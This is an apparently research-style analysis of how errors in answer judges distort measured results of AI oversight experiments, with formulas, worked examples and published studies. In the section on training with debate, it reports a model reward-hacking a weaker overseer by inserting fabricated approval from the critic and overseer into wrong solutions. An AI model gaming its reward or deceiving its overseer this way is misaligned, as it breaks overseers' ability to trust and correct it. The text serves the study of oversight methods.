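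The intervals also assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful when several overseers answer the same question. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question. With k answers per question and a correlation of ρ, n answers give about as much information as n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At Xin's correlation, eight answers to one question are equivalent to 1.7 independent answers, and 100 answers spread over 50 questions are equivalent to about 65. The correlation may be lower for answers from people than for repeated attempts by one model, but it is still better to audit one answer to each of many questions.

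If the judge's error rates may differ between arms, each arm needs its own sample of audited answers. Auditing 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers in each of three arms, with two experts marking each answer, requires 1,200 marks. That is 20 hours of work at a minute per mark, and specialist questions can take much longer.

Sampling more heavily from the types of question on which the judge is unreliable can reduce the number of human marks needed for a corrected estimate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates a reduction of up to 12.9% when the judge is much better on some types than on others, but barely 2% when the differences are moderate. For most oversight experiments, this probably isn't worth the added complexity.

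### What agreement scores hide

Many studies report only how often the judge agrees with people, or the chance-corrected version, Cohen's kappa. Neither distinguishes a judge that is too strict from one that is too lenient. Suppose experts mark 700 of 1,000 answers correct. One judge's only mistakes are rejecting 60 of the correct answers, and another's are accepting 60 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the experts 94% of the time, and their kappas are 0.86 and 0.85. But the measured accuracy is 64% with the strict judge and 76% with the lenient one.

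The published counts from QuArch show a milder version of the same problem. Experts marked 504 of the 925 answers correct, or 54.5%.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.4% | 0.79 | 47 | 51 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 0.76 | 67 | 43 | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 87.0% | 0.74 | 84 | 36 | 59.7% |

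Qwen's agreement with the experts is only 2.4 points lower than Claude's, but Qwen accepted almost twice as many wrong answers. Claude's estimate of overall accuracy was nearly right because the wrong answers it accepted happened to offset the right answers it rejected. These errors might not offset each other in an experiment where overseers are right more often.

When most answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything can still have high agreement, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Correcting for chance helps, but *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) cautions that kappa becomes unstable when nearly all items get the same rating, which may happen in an arm with very good assistance. Experimenters should therefore publish the four audit counts and the number of answers in each group so that readers can calculate the measures they need.

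### How far experts agree with one another

An audit can't measure the judge's errors more precisely than the experts can identify them. In QuArch, 11 experts in computer architecture and hardware marked 925 answers. Two experts first judged whether each answer was correct. They agreed 90.9% of the time, and a third expert decided the remaining 84 answers. QuArch argues that Claude is a suitable judge because it agreed with the experts' majority about as often, 89.4% of the time. However, this compares agreement between individuals with agreement with a majority, and it doesn't show whether Claude and the experts make the same kinds of mistakes.

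Disagreement on this scale matters a lot when errors are rare. If two experts each misjudge a share e of answers independently, they will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 9.1% therefore implies that e is about 5%. Suppose all 100 audited acceptances in the earlier example were correct. A single expert with this error rate would mark about five of them wrong, and f would appear to be 13% when it was zero. Adding a second expert and a process for settling disputes would remove most of these mistakes, but not those caused by a misconception both experts share.

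How much experts disagree depends on the task:

- Short answers: two people marked 400 answers against references for *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026). Their kappa was at least 0.95 on maths but 0.85 on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.
- University entrance exams: in *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers applied yes-or-no criteria to open-ended answers and agreed 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.
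- Full maths solutions: in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a second marker using the same rubric gave exactly the same score 82% of the time.

Audits of final answers can therefore be more precise than audits of reasoning, at least in maths.

Very high agreement can also be uninformative. The three annotators in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) agreed on 91% to 97% of items, but only after discussing their disagreements, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't measure independent agreement. In Xin's study, two people agreed on all 200 answers that both marked. Xin calls this unusual for a task with ambiguous cases and recommends repeating the check with a stricter procedure. Experimenters should report agreement based on marks saved before any discussion.

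Lee, Zeng and colleagues' correction method assumes that experts never disagree or that a fixed procedure has settled their disputes. But a label can remain uncertain after a dispute is settled. The experimenter can show how much this uncertainty matters by calculating s and f three times: with the settled labels, with every disputed answer counted as correct, and with every disputed answer counted as wrong. Disputed answers are probably the hardest to judge, so leaving them out would make the answer judge look better than it is.

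## How judge errors change the measured accuracy of an overseer

With estimates of s and f from an audit, the experimenter can calculate how much the answer judge's mistakes changed the results. The simplest case assumes that these mistakes are independent of the overseer's, which does not hold if the two share errors. Under this assumption, the judge is as likely to reject a correct answer that the overseer accepts as one that the overseer rejects, and the same goes for wrong answers.

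### Levels and differences in answer scoring

In answer scoring, the measured accuracy is the total of the true matches and the false matches:

m = p × s + (1 − p) × f = f + (s − f) × p.

This holds even without independence, because s and f are simply shares of the overseer's own answers. As true accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, measured accuracy rises in a straight line from f to s. For a judge with s = 0.92 and f = 0.05:

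| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.4% | +2.4 |
| 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 57.2% | −2.8 |
| 70% | 65.9% | −4.1 |
| 90% | 83.3% | −6.7 |
| 100% | 92.0% | −8.0 |

Setting m equal to p gives the crossover point, where the two kinds of error cancel:

p = f / (f + 1 − s).

Below this point, the judge makes more false matches than false mismatches, so the overseer's measured accuracy is too high, and above it the measured accuracy is too low. In the table, the judge still gets about 6% of the marks wrong at the crossover, half in each direction.

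A lenient judge has a higher crossover. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, whose crossover is 75%. With this judge, an overseer with a true accuracy of 50% would have a measured accuracy of 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would have a measured accuracy of 84%. They warn that some reported improvements in AI systems may come from errors like these.

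If two arms have the same s and f, the judge shrinks the difference between them:

m₂ − m₁ = (s − f) × (p₂ − p₁).

With the judge from the table, true accuracies of 60% and 70% are measured as 57.2% and 65.9%, so the measured gain is 8.7 points instead of 10. The better arm still scores higher as long as s is larger than f, but the smaller difference is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 350 answers per arm with perfect marking and about 490 with this judge.

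### Error rates that differ between arms

The comparison is much less safe when the judge treats the arms differently. The measured difference is then

m₂ − m₁ = (s₁ − f₁)(p₂ − p₁) + p₂(s₂ − s₁) + (1 − p₂)(f₂ − f₁).

Suppose s is still 0.92 in the arm with a true accuracy of 60% but 0.82 in the arm with 70%. The better arm's measured accuracy is then 58.9%, and the measured gain shrinks from 8.7 points to 1.7. If s in the better arm fell below about 0.80, that arm would appear worse. This could happen with a rule-based script, since scripts tend to miss more of the correct answers from stronger models.

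Under this formula, differences in sensitivity (s) matter more than differences in f when overseers are usually right. In an arm with a true accuracy of 70%, a one-point change in s moves the result by 0.7 points, and a one-point change in f moves it by 0.3.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. When the language model Mistral Large graded them, Gemma 3 scored 69.9% and Qwen 82.6%, so Gemma 3's 4.8-point lead became a 12.7-point deficit. When Gemma 4 31B graded them, the deficit was 11.5 points.

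The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. In the audited third of the questions, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, which by itself would lower Gemma 3's score by about 18 points. Gemma 4 also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the problem probably lay in how Gemma 3 wrote its responses rather than in one particular judge.

These markers had a harder task than matching an answer to a reference. They saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not the final answer letter or a reference answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Mistral Large accepted more than 60% of each model's wrong answers. A judge with a reference should rarely cause such a large reversal, but it could cause a smaller one in the same way.

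A plausible measured difference between models doesn't show that the judge's error rates are the same for both. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as judge, put the two models' accuracies at 72.3% and 69.8%, when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The measured difference of 2.5 points is close to the true difference of 2.6 points only by luck. If the judge's error rates had been the same for both models, it would have measured a difference of less than half a point.

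Fiedler recommends checking whether s − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the same for the models being compared. A difference is a useful warning sign, but equal values don't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose s is 0.90 and f is 0.05 in one arm, and s is 0.95 and f is 0.10 in the other. Then s − f is 0.85 in both, but the second arm's measured accuracy will be 5 points too high relative to the first, whatever the true accuracies are. Experimenters should compare s and f separately.

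### Correct answers in the rejected pool

In verdict scoring, the judge's errors affect the labels, and even a small error rate can have a large effect. Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of an AI system's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and the answer judge has s = 0.90 and f = 0.02. The overseer's false-acceptance rate, here 20%, is often the most important result because it is the share of the AI's mistakes that get past the overseer.

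If the AI system gives 1,000 answers and 700 are correct, the judge wrongly rejects 70 correct answers and rightly rejects 294 wrong ones. The experimenter labels all 364 as wrong. The overseer accepts 63 of the 70 correct answers and about 59 of the 294 wrong ones, or 122 of the 364 in total. Its measured false-acceptance rate is therefore 33.5% instead of 20%.

Now suppose a stronger AI system gets 900 of the 1,000 right. The judge rejects 90 correct answers and 98 wrong ones. The overseer accepts 81 of the 90 and about 20 of the 98, so its measured false-acceptance rate is 53.5%. The overseer hasn't changed, and it now accepts only 20 wrong answers per thousand instead of 60 because the AI system makes fewer mistakes. The measured rate is high because almost half of the answers the judge rejected are correct, and each one the overseer accepts is counted as a mistake.

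The share of the rejected pool that is actually correct is

c = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If the overseer accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, its measured false-acceptance rate is (1 − c) × b + c × a. The table shows results for the same overseer as the AI system improves.

| AI's true accuracy | Correct answers in the rejected pool | Measured false-acceptance rate | Verdicts that are truly right | Verdicts that agree with the labels |
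|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 26.5% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| 70% | 19% | 33.5% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| 90% | 48% | 53.5% | 89.0% | 81.7% |
| 95% | 66% | 66.2% | 89.5% | 81.8% |

The last column barely changes, so an experimenter who reports only overall agreement won't notice the problem. One who reports the false-acceptance rate may conclude that people or weaker models lose control as AI systems get stronger. Many researchers already fear this outcome, so they may not question the result. The distortion grows if the judge also misses more correct answers from the stronger system. At 90% accuracy, lowering s from 0.90 to 0.85 would raise the measured false-acceptance rate from 53.5% to 60.6%.

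Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes an example in which 20% of patients have typhoid and the older test misses half of them but never gives a false alarm. The new test truly clears 90% of healthy patients, but appears to clear only 82.2%, because some of the patients the older test counted as healthy are ill. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that the gap between a test's true and measured specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) rises steeply with the share of patients who are ill.

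The reverse happens when few answers are correct. Wrong answers then make up a larger share of those the judge marks as matches, so the overseer appears to reject more correct answers than it does. If only 10% of the AI system's answers were right, the overseer in the example would seem to accept 78% of correct answers instead of 90%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found both patterns in simulations of medical tests.

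Judge errors distort a comparison of two oversight methods even when both are tested on the same AI answers, which keeps the contamination equal. At an AI accuracy of 90%, a method that cuts the true false-acceptance rate from 20% to 10% appears to cut it only from 53.5% to 48.3%. Another method might leave the true false-acceptance rate at 20% but raise the share of correct answers the overseer accepts from 90% to 98%. Although this is purely an improvement, it raises the measured false-acceptance rate from 53.5% to 57.3%. A method that only makes overseers more suspicious would lower the measured rate by more than it should.

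Exact tests avoid the errors that come from matching answers to a reference. Elasky and colleagues ran hidden tests on code and found that debate helped in their most capable pairings of models. A matching script that missed many correct answers would probably have made these gains harder to see, because the strongest AI systems would have had the highest share of wrong labels.

### Matthews correlation

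Some researchers summarise an overseer's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which combines all four possible outcomes. Let A be the number of answers labelled correct that the overseer accepts, B the number labelled wrong that it accepts, C the number labelled correct that it rejects, and D the number labelled wrong that it rejects. Then

MCC = (A × D − B × C) / √[(A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C)].

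The result is 1 if every verdict agrees with its label, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the labels, and −1 if every verdict is the opposite of its label. With 700 correct answers in 1,000, the overseer in the example has A = 568, B = 122, C = 68 and D = 242, which gives an MCC of 0.58.

If the errors are independent, the measured MCC equals the overseer's true MCC multiplied by the answer judge's MCC, which is calculated by comparing the judge's labels with the truth.

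| AI's true accuracy | Overseer's true MCC | Answer judge's MCC | Measured MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

Researchers often choose MCC because it is less sensitive than accuracy to an uneven mix of correct and wrong answers, but the mix still affects it. Even with perfect labels, the MCC of an unchanging overseer falls from 0.69 to 0.56 as the AI system's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, and the judge's errors make the fall steeper.

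Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations. Measures that should not depend on the mix of cases, such as Youden's J, do depend on it when the reference is imperfect. Foody also found that MCC can be too high, and that a classifier no better than a coin toss can get a fairly high score. This can happen only when the judge and the overseer share errors, because with independent errors the overseer's score is multiplied by the judge's MCC, which can only bring it closer to zero.

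### Training a model with debate

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used both accuracy and MCC in an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its overseer's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems like those in the AIME competition. The overseer was a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

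In the baseline arm, the overseer read a model's solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. It voted eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes for the solution. In the debate arm, the overseer also read a short critique. The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. In a third arm, an answer checker replaced the overseer and rewarded the model when its final answer matched the reference. The researchers used this arm as an approximate ceiling.

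The answer checker also supplied the accuracy figures for all three arms. These are accuracies of the trained model, not of the overseer.

| Arm | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Overseer reads the solution | 72.63% |
| Debate | Overseer reads the solution and a critique | 74.74% |
| Checker-trained | Answer checker compares the final answer with the reference | 77.30% |

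The difference in peaks is small, and the researchers emphasize what happened afterwards. In the baseline arm, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy and the overseer's MCC fell. By 30% through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the overseer or the critic, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The overseer's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

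In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because its long critiques persuaded the overseer, so the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Adding a rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the standard overseer, and Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed rebuttals. A rebuttal did help when Kenton and colleagues weakened the overseer by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words.

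### How much of the gap debate recovered

Kenton and colleagues summarise the peaks with the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between baseline and ceiling that debate covers:

(debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

If the checker has the same s and f in every arm, its errors shrink the top and bottom of this ratio by the same factor, s − f, which cancels out. For example, if f is 0 and s is 0.95 everywhere, the true peaks are 76.5%, 78.7% and 81.4%, and debate still recovers 45% of the gap.

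But small differences in the judge's error rates between arms can change the ratio a lot, because its numerator and denominator are both only a few points. For example, if f is 0 in every arm and s is 0.95 in the baseline and debate arms but 0.96 in the checker-trained arm, the true ceiling is 77.30/0.96, or 80.5% instead of 81.4%, and debate recovers about 55% of the gap. If s were 0.96 only in the debate arm instead, debate would recover only about 29%. These error rates are invented, and nothing in the study suggests that they are the real ones.

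The checker-trained arm may differ somewhat because training on the checker's verdicts rewards a model for writing answers in forms the checker accepts, as well as for solving problems. Part of that arm's lead could come from better formatting, in which case 45% is too low. The model could also learn to exploit false matches, but this would matter less because fewer of its answers are wrong. One point of f in that arm alone would raise the ratio to 47%.

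The study doesn't establish how large these effects are. Its appendices describe the statistics, prompts and extra experiments, but don't report the checker's sensitivity or false-match rate. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easy to check, but some sample problems in the appendices have answers that are harder to check. One is to find all values of x that make three expressions a geometric sequence. The model answers 64 and 1/4, but x = 1/4 gives the sequence −2, 0, 0, which some definitions of a geometric sequence exclude.

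In another sample, the task is to find the minimum of an expression. The correct answer is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. The model gave (11√105 − 81)/2, or about 15.86, and the overseer rightly rejected it. The two numbers differ by only 0.7%, so a checker with a 1% tolerance would have accepted the wrong answer and counted the overseer's verdict as a mistake.

The 45% is best read as a rough estimate, because chance adds further uncertainty. The baseline figure combines three training runs and the debate figure four, but the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the ratio would be 66%. The researchers also picked each run's peak using the same validation samples they used to measure it, which favours points in training that scored well by chance. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that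 this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one question as independent.

### Which findings depend on the checker

The checker would have to be about 2.8 points more sensitive in the debate arm, for example 97.8% compared with 95%, to account for all of debate's 2.1-point lead over the baseline. This is possible but not especially likely, because both arms took the last boxed expression as the answer and the checker rewarded neither for writing answers in a convenient form.

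Checker errors are a much less likely explanation for the baseline's decline. The rising reward comes from the overseer's votes, so the checker can't have affected it. If the checker's error rates stayed constant, measured accuracy could fall only if true accuracy fell too. Measured accuracy could also fall if the checker rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the model's solutions became messier. But at a true accuracy of about 76%, even a 5-point decline would require the checker's sensitivity to drop by 6 or 7 points during training. Missing answer boxes can't easily explain such a drop, because the model was penalized for leaving out the box and its reward would have fallen.

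Contaminated labels also don't explain why MCC fell as the baseline model's accuracy declined. Fewer correct answers would have ended up in the rejected pool, so the measured MCC of an unchanging overseer should have risen slightly. Contamination could explain a small part of the fall early in training, while the model was still improving. For the overseer in the earlier example, a rise in the AI's accuracy from 65% to 73% would lower the measured MCC from 0.60 to 0.57.

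The transcripts provide evidence that doesn't depend on the checker. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver must count the possible orders after lunch. The right answer is 704. Late in baseline training, the model answered 128 and surrounded its solution with made-up approval from the critic and the overseer. The overseer accepted it in its first recorded vote. A reader can confirm this is reward hacking by solving the problem.

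Another experiment used the checker's labels to train the critic directly. In one version, the critic learned reasonably well to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. In the other, it had to convince the frozen overseer of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the overseer may be too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason, since the critic learned from the same kind of labels when it only had to classify.

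Checker errors could contribute more to one other result. The checker-trained model earned noticeably more reward on its training problems than on the validation problems, while the gap was much smaller for models rewarded by the overseer. Kenton and colleagues don't know why. If some reference answers are wrong, a model can earn reward on the training problems by memorising them, but this won't help it on new problems. Auditing the references would show whether enough of them are wrong for this to matter.

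## When the answer judge and the overseer make the same mistakes

The formulas for verdict scoring assumed that the answer judge's errors are unrelated to the overseer's. Unrelated errors usually make a good overseer look worse than it is, but shared errors can make it look better because the overseer gets credit for mistakes that the answer judge also makes.

### How shared errors reverse the bias

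Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The answer judge accepts every correct answer (s = 1) and 10% of the wrong ones (f = 0.10), so its only mistakes are 30 false matches. The overseer accepts 630 of the correct answers (90%) and 60 of the 300 wrong ones (20%). It correctly accepts 630 answers and correctly rejects 240, so its true accuracy is 870/1,000, or 87%.

If the errors are independent, the overseer accepts 20% of the judge's 30 false matches, or 6, and gains an undeserved point for each. It rightly rejects the other 24 and loses a point for each, so its verdicts agree with 852 labels and its measured accuracy is 85.2%.

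Now suppose the overseer accepts 24 of the 30 false matches, so that the judge and the overseer both accept the same 8% of the wrong answers. The overseer gets credit for accepting those 24 and loses credit for rejecting the other 6, which raises its measured accuracy to 88.8%. Its measured false-acceptance rate also improves. Of the 60 wrong answers it accepts, 24 are labeled "correct", so only 36 count as false acceptances. The judge rejected 270 answers, so the measured rate is 36/270, or 13.3%, instead of 20%.

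In general,

measured accuracy − true accuracy = (share of answers both get wrong) − (share only the judge gets wrong).

An overseer therefore looks more accurate than it is when it shares more than half of the judge's errors. The table keeps both error rates fixed and varies only how many errors they share.

| Judge errors that the overseer shares | Correlation on wrong answers | Measured accuracy (true: 87%) | Measured false-acceptance rate (true: 20%) |
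|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 0 | 85.2% | 20.0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.25 | 87.0% | 16.7% |
| 24 of 30 | 0.50 | 88.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 of 30 | 0.67 | 90.0% | 11.1% |

In the second row, the measured accuracy happens to be exactly right, but the false-acceptance rate is still too low.

Shared errors can also make a good method look harmful. In the case with 24 shared errors, suppose two new methods each help the overseer catch 24 more wrong answers, which raises its true accuracy to 89.4% in both cases. Method A catches the 24 that the judge also missed. Those answers are labeled correct, so each catch is scored as an error, and measured accuracy falls from 88.8% to 86.4%. Method B catches 24 that the judge had rejected, and measured accuracy rises to 91.2%.

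Shared errors raise the false-match rate, f. A person working alone makes human mistakes, which a model judge may have no tendency to repeat. A person working with an AI assistant may adopt the assistant's mistakes, and a judge from the same model family as the assistant may be more likely to accept them. Suppose s = 1 and the person's true accuracy is 60% with or without help, but f is 2% without help and 12% with it. The measured accuracy is then 60.8% without help and 64.8% with it, so the assistant appears to add four percentage points even though it didn't improve true accuracy.

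### Dependence given the truth

An overseer and a judge that are both usually right will agree most of the time even if they never make the same mistake. Detecting shared errors therefore requires looking at correct and wrong answers separately. If their verdicts are still correlated within either group, statisticians call them conditionally dependent.

Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, sets out a way of writing this that comes from Vacek. Let a be the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts and b the share of wrong ones. Then

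share of correct answers that both accept = a × s + δ

share of wrong answers that both accept = b × f + ε.

The terms δ and ε are zero when the errors are independent and positive when the overseer and the judge tend to err together. In the example, b × f is 2%, but both accept 8% of the wrong answers, so ε is 0.06. Dependence adds 2 × [p × δ + (1 − p) × ε] to the measured accuracy, here 2 × 0.3 × 0.06, or 3.6 points. The factor of two is there because the individual error rates are fixed, so for every extra wrong answer that both accept, there is an extra one that both reject. The correlation is ε divided by √[b(1 − b) × f(1 − f)], or 0.06/0.12 = 0.5.

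Vacek (1985) examined the effect of leaving these terms out of a method that estimates the error rates of two medical tests from their results in two populations, without treating either test as the truth. Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988) reports Vacek's finding that positive dependence generally makes the estimated error rates too low, and that the estimate of how common the disease is can be too high or too low.

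In Torrance's simulations with three or four observers, those who shared errors looked more accurate than they were, and an independent observer in the same group looked less accurate. An overseer who doesn't share the answer judge's blind spots can also look less accurate than it is if other overseers in the experiment do share them.

Using one test as the truth for another, as verdict scoring does, can have an even larger effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* also compares its hypothetical new test, which actually clears 90% of healthy patients, with a reference test that is 85% accurate on both sick and healthy ones. The new test appears to clear 87.0% of healthy patients if the two tests' errors are independent, but 93.5% or 98.3% if they are correlated, depending on the strength of the correlation. In an oversight experiment, the 98.3% result would be like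 measuring a false-acceptance rate of 1.7% for an overseer whose actual rate is 10%.

### One model in both roles

The simplest case of shared errors is self-marking, in which one model is both the overseer and the answer judge. If the model has no reference in either role and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, its measured accuracy is 100% no matter how often it is wrong. Giving the judge a reference prevents this, but the two roles may still share some errors.

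There is little direct evidence on how much remains. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that using one model both to mark answers and as part of the method under test could inflate that method's results. They expect the low error rate of model judges to limit the effect, but didn't measure it. The QuArch results for Gemini's own wrong answers point the same way, but the sample is small.

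Giving the same model a new prompt doesn't reliably make it an independent judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) built ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompts each and had them choose the better of two responses. On one dataset, two judges built from the same model shared fewer errors than judges built from different models, but on another they shared more. Retraining with a different random seed doesn't help much either. Two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

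### Different models with similar errors

Different companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the answer judge and the overseer may share errors even when they are different models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common label among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula used earlier for several answers to one question, the nine models together were about as informative as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges.

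All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would have all been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings that the models agreed on, since the items came from a collection made for studying how people disagree. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

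Hossain and colleagues found that using frontier judges from different providers did little to reduce shared errors. The average error correlation between these judges was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56. These three were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Correlations between frontier and open-weight judges were much lower, averaging 0.07.

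If the correlation were 0.42 on the 300 wrong answers in the earlier example, the overseer's measured accuracy would be 88.2% and its measured false-acceptance rate 14.4%. With a correlation of 0.07, they would be 85.7% and 19.1%. These figures are only illustrations, because neither study tested matching against a reference. Their judges had to work out the right verdict themselves, which gives shared misconceptions much more influence than they have when a judge matches answers to a reference.

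### A common preference for length or style

An overseer and an answer judge can also share errors because both respond to something other than correctness. Santilli and colleagues showed this for methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. Researchers usually score these methods with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

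Calculating AUROC requires judging which answers are correct, and those judgments can be wrong. Santilli and colleagues proved that if the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, they add noise and can pull results towards 0.5, but don't systematically favour any method. If the errors and the scores depend on a common factor, the results favour some methods over others.

They then compared eight uncertainty methods on four datasets, using answers from four models and seven ways of marking them. Answer length affected both the uncertainty scores and the marks. One method multiplies the probabilities of all the words or word fragments in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers look more uncertain. ROUGE-L, a common measure of how much wording two texts share, also tends to give longer answers lower scores in its usual form. A long correct answer can therefore get a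 high uncertainty score and be marked wrong, which makes the uncertainty method look better than it is.

The clearest evidence came from using answer length as the uncertainty score. Length did about as well as real methods when the marking relied on shared wording or text similarity, but came last when language models did the marking. The language models' marks also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. An oversight experiment could have the same problem if its overseers distrust long answers and its matching script often rejects them.

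A weak common preference does little harm, however. Suppose a share w of the wrong answers are long. If Δb is the difference between the overseer's acceptance rates for long and short wrong answers, and Δf is the same difference for the judge, then length alone produces

ε = w × (1 − w) × Δb × Δf.

If half of the wrong answers are long, and the overseer accepts 30% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones while the judge accepts 15% and 5%, then ε is only 0.005. In the earlier example, this would raise measured accuracy by 0.3 points and lower the measured false-acceptance rate from 20% to 19.4%. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports similar results from simulated medical tests, where ignoring a moderate common influence usually caused little bias.

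The common influence has to be very strong to produce the 24 shared errors in the example. One way is for a tenth of the wrong answers to be so convincing that the overseer accepts 95% of them and the judge accepts 82%. Of the remaining wrong answers, the overseer would accept about 12% and the judge 2%. A popular misconception could have an effect this strong, but a mild preference for longer answers could not.

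### When the judge follows its own answer

An answer judge that has the reference can still make the same mistakes as the overseer if it relies on what it learned in training instead. Suppose the same model fills both roles, and its training has led it to treat a correct reference answer as false. It rejects an AI system's correct answer when acting as the overseer. It then rejects that answer again as the judge, even though the answer matches the reference, so the overseer's wrong verdict is scored as correct.

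*Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones to test whether judges ignore the reference. For example, when the question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A same-type swap replaces him with another person, Joyce John II, and a different-type swap replaces him with Paris. Each question comes with two full-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The judge marks both answers against each reference and should accept whichever answer matches the reference it is given, even if that reference is absurd.

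The study tested 13 judges on four datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the judges on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Judge | Original reference | Same-type swap | Original reference | Different-type swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 59.3 | 89.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 89.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 94.6 | 40.6 |
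| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.7 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 66.1 |

With same-type swaps, GPT-4o lost 37.3 points and GPT-5 lost 2.8, calculated before rounding. GPT-4o's score of 59.3% is poor, since a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Most of the losses came from judges rejecting answers that matched the replacement, and fewer came from accepting answers that contradicted it.

Larger models weren't consistently better. Asking for reasoning, giving more detailed instructions, and taking a vote among several sampled verdicts each failed to solve the problem. However, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the standard version, and GPT-5 lost little except when the replacement was the wrong type. An experimenter using a recent reasoning model should therefore expect a smaller problem than with GPT-4o, but should still test for it.

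These swaps show what a judge does when the reference conflicts with its own answer, but not how often the two conflict. In ordinary marking, most references are right, and a strong model will agree with them on easy questions. With the original references in the same-type tests, GPT-4o gave the correct verdict 96.5% to 98.5% of the time across the four datasets.

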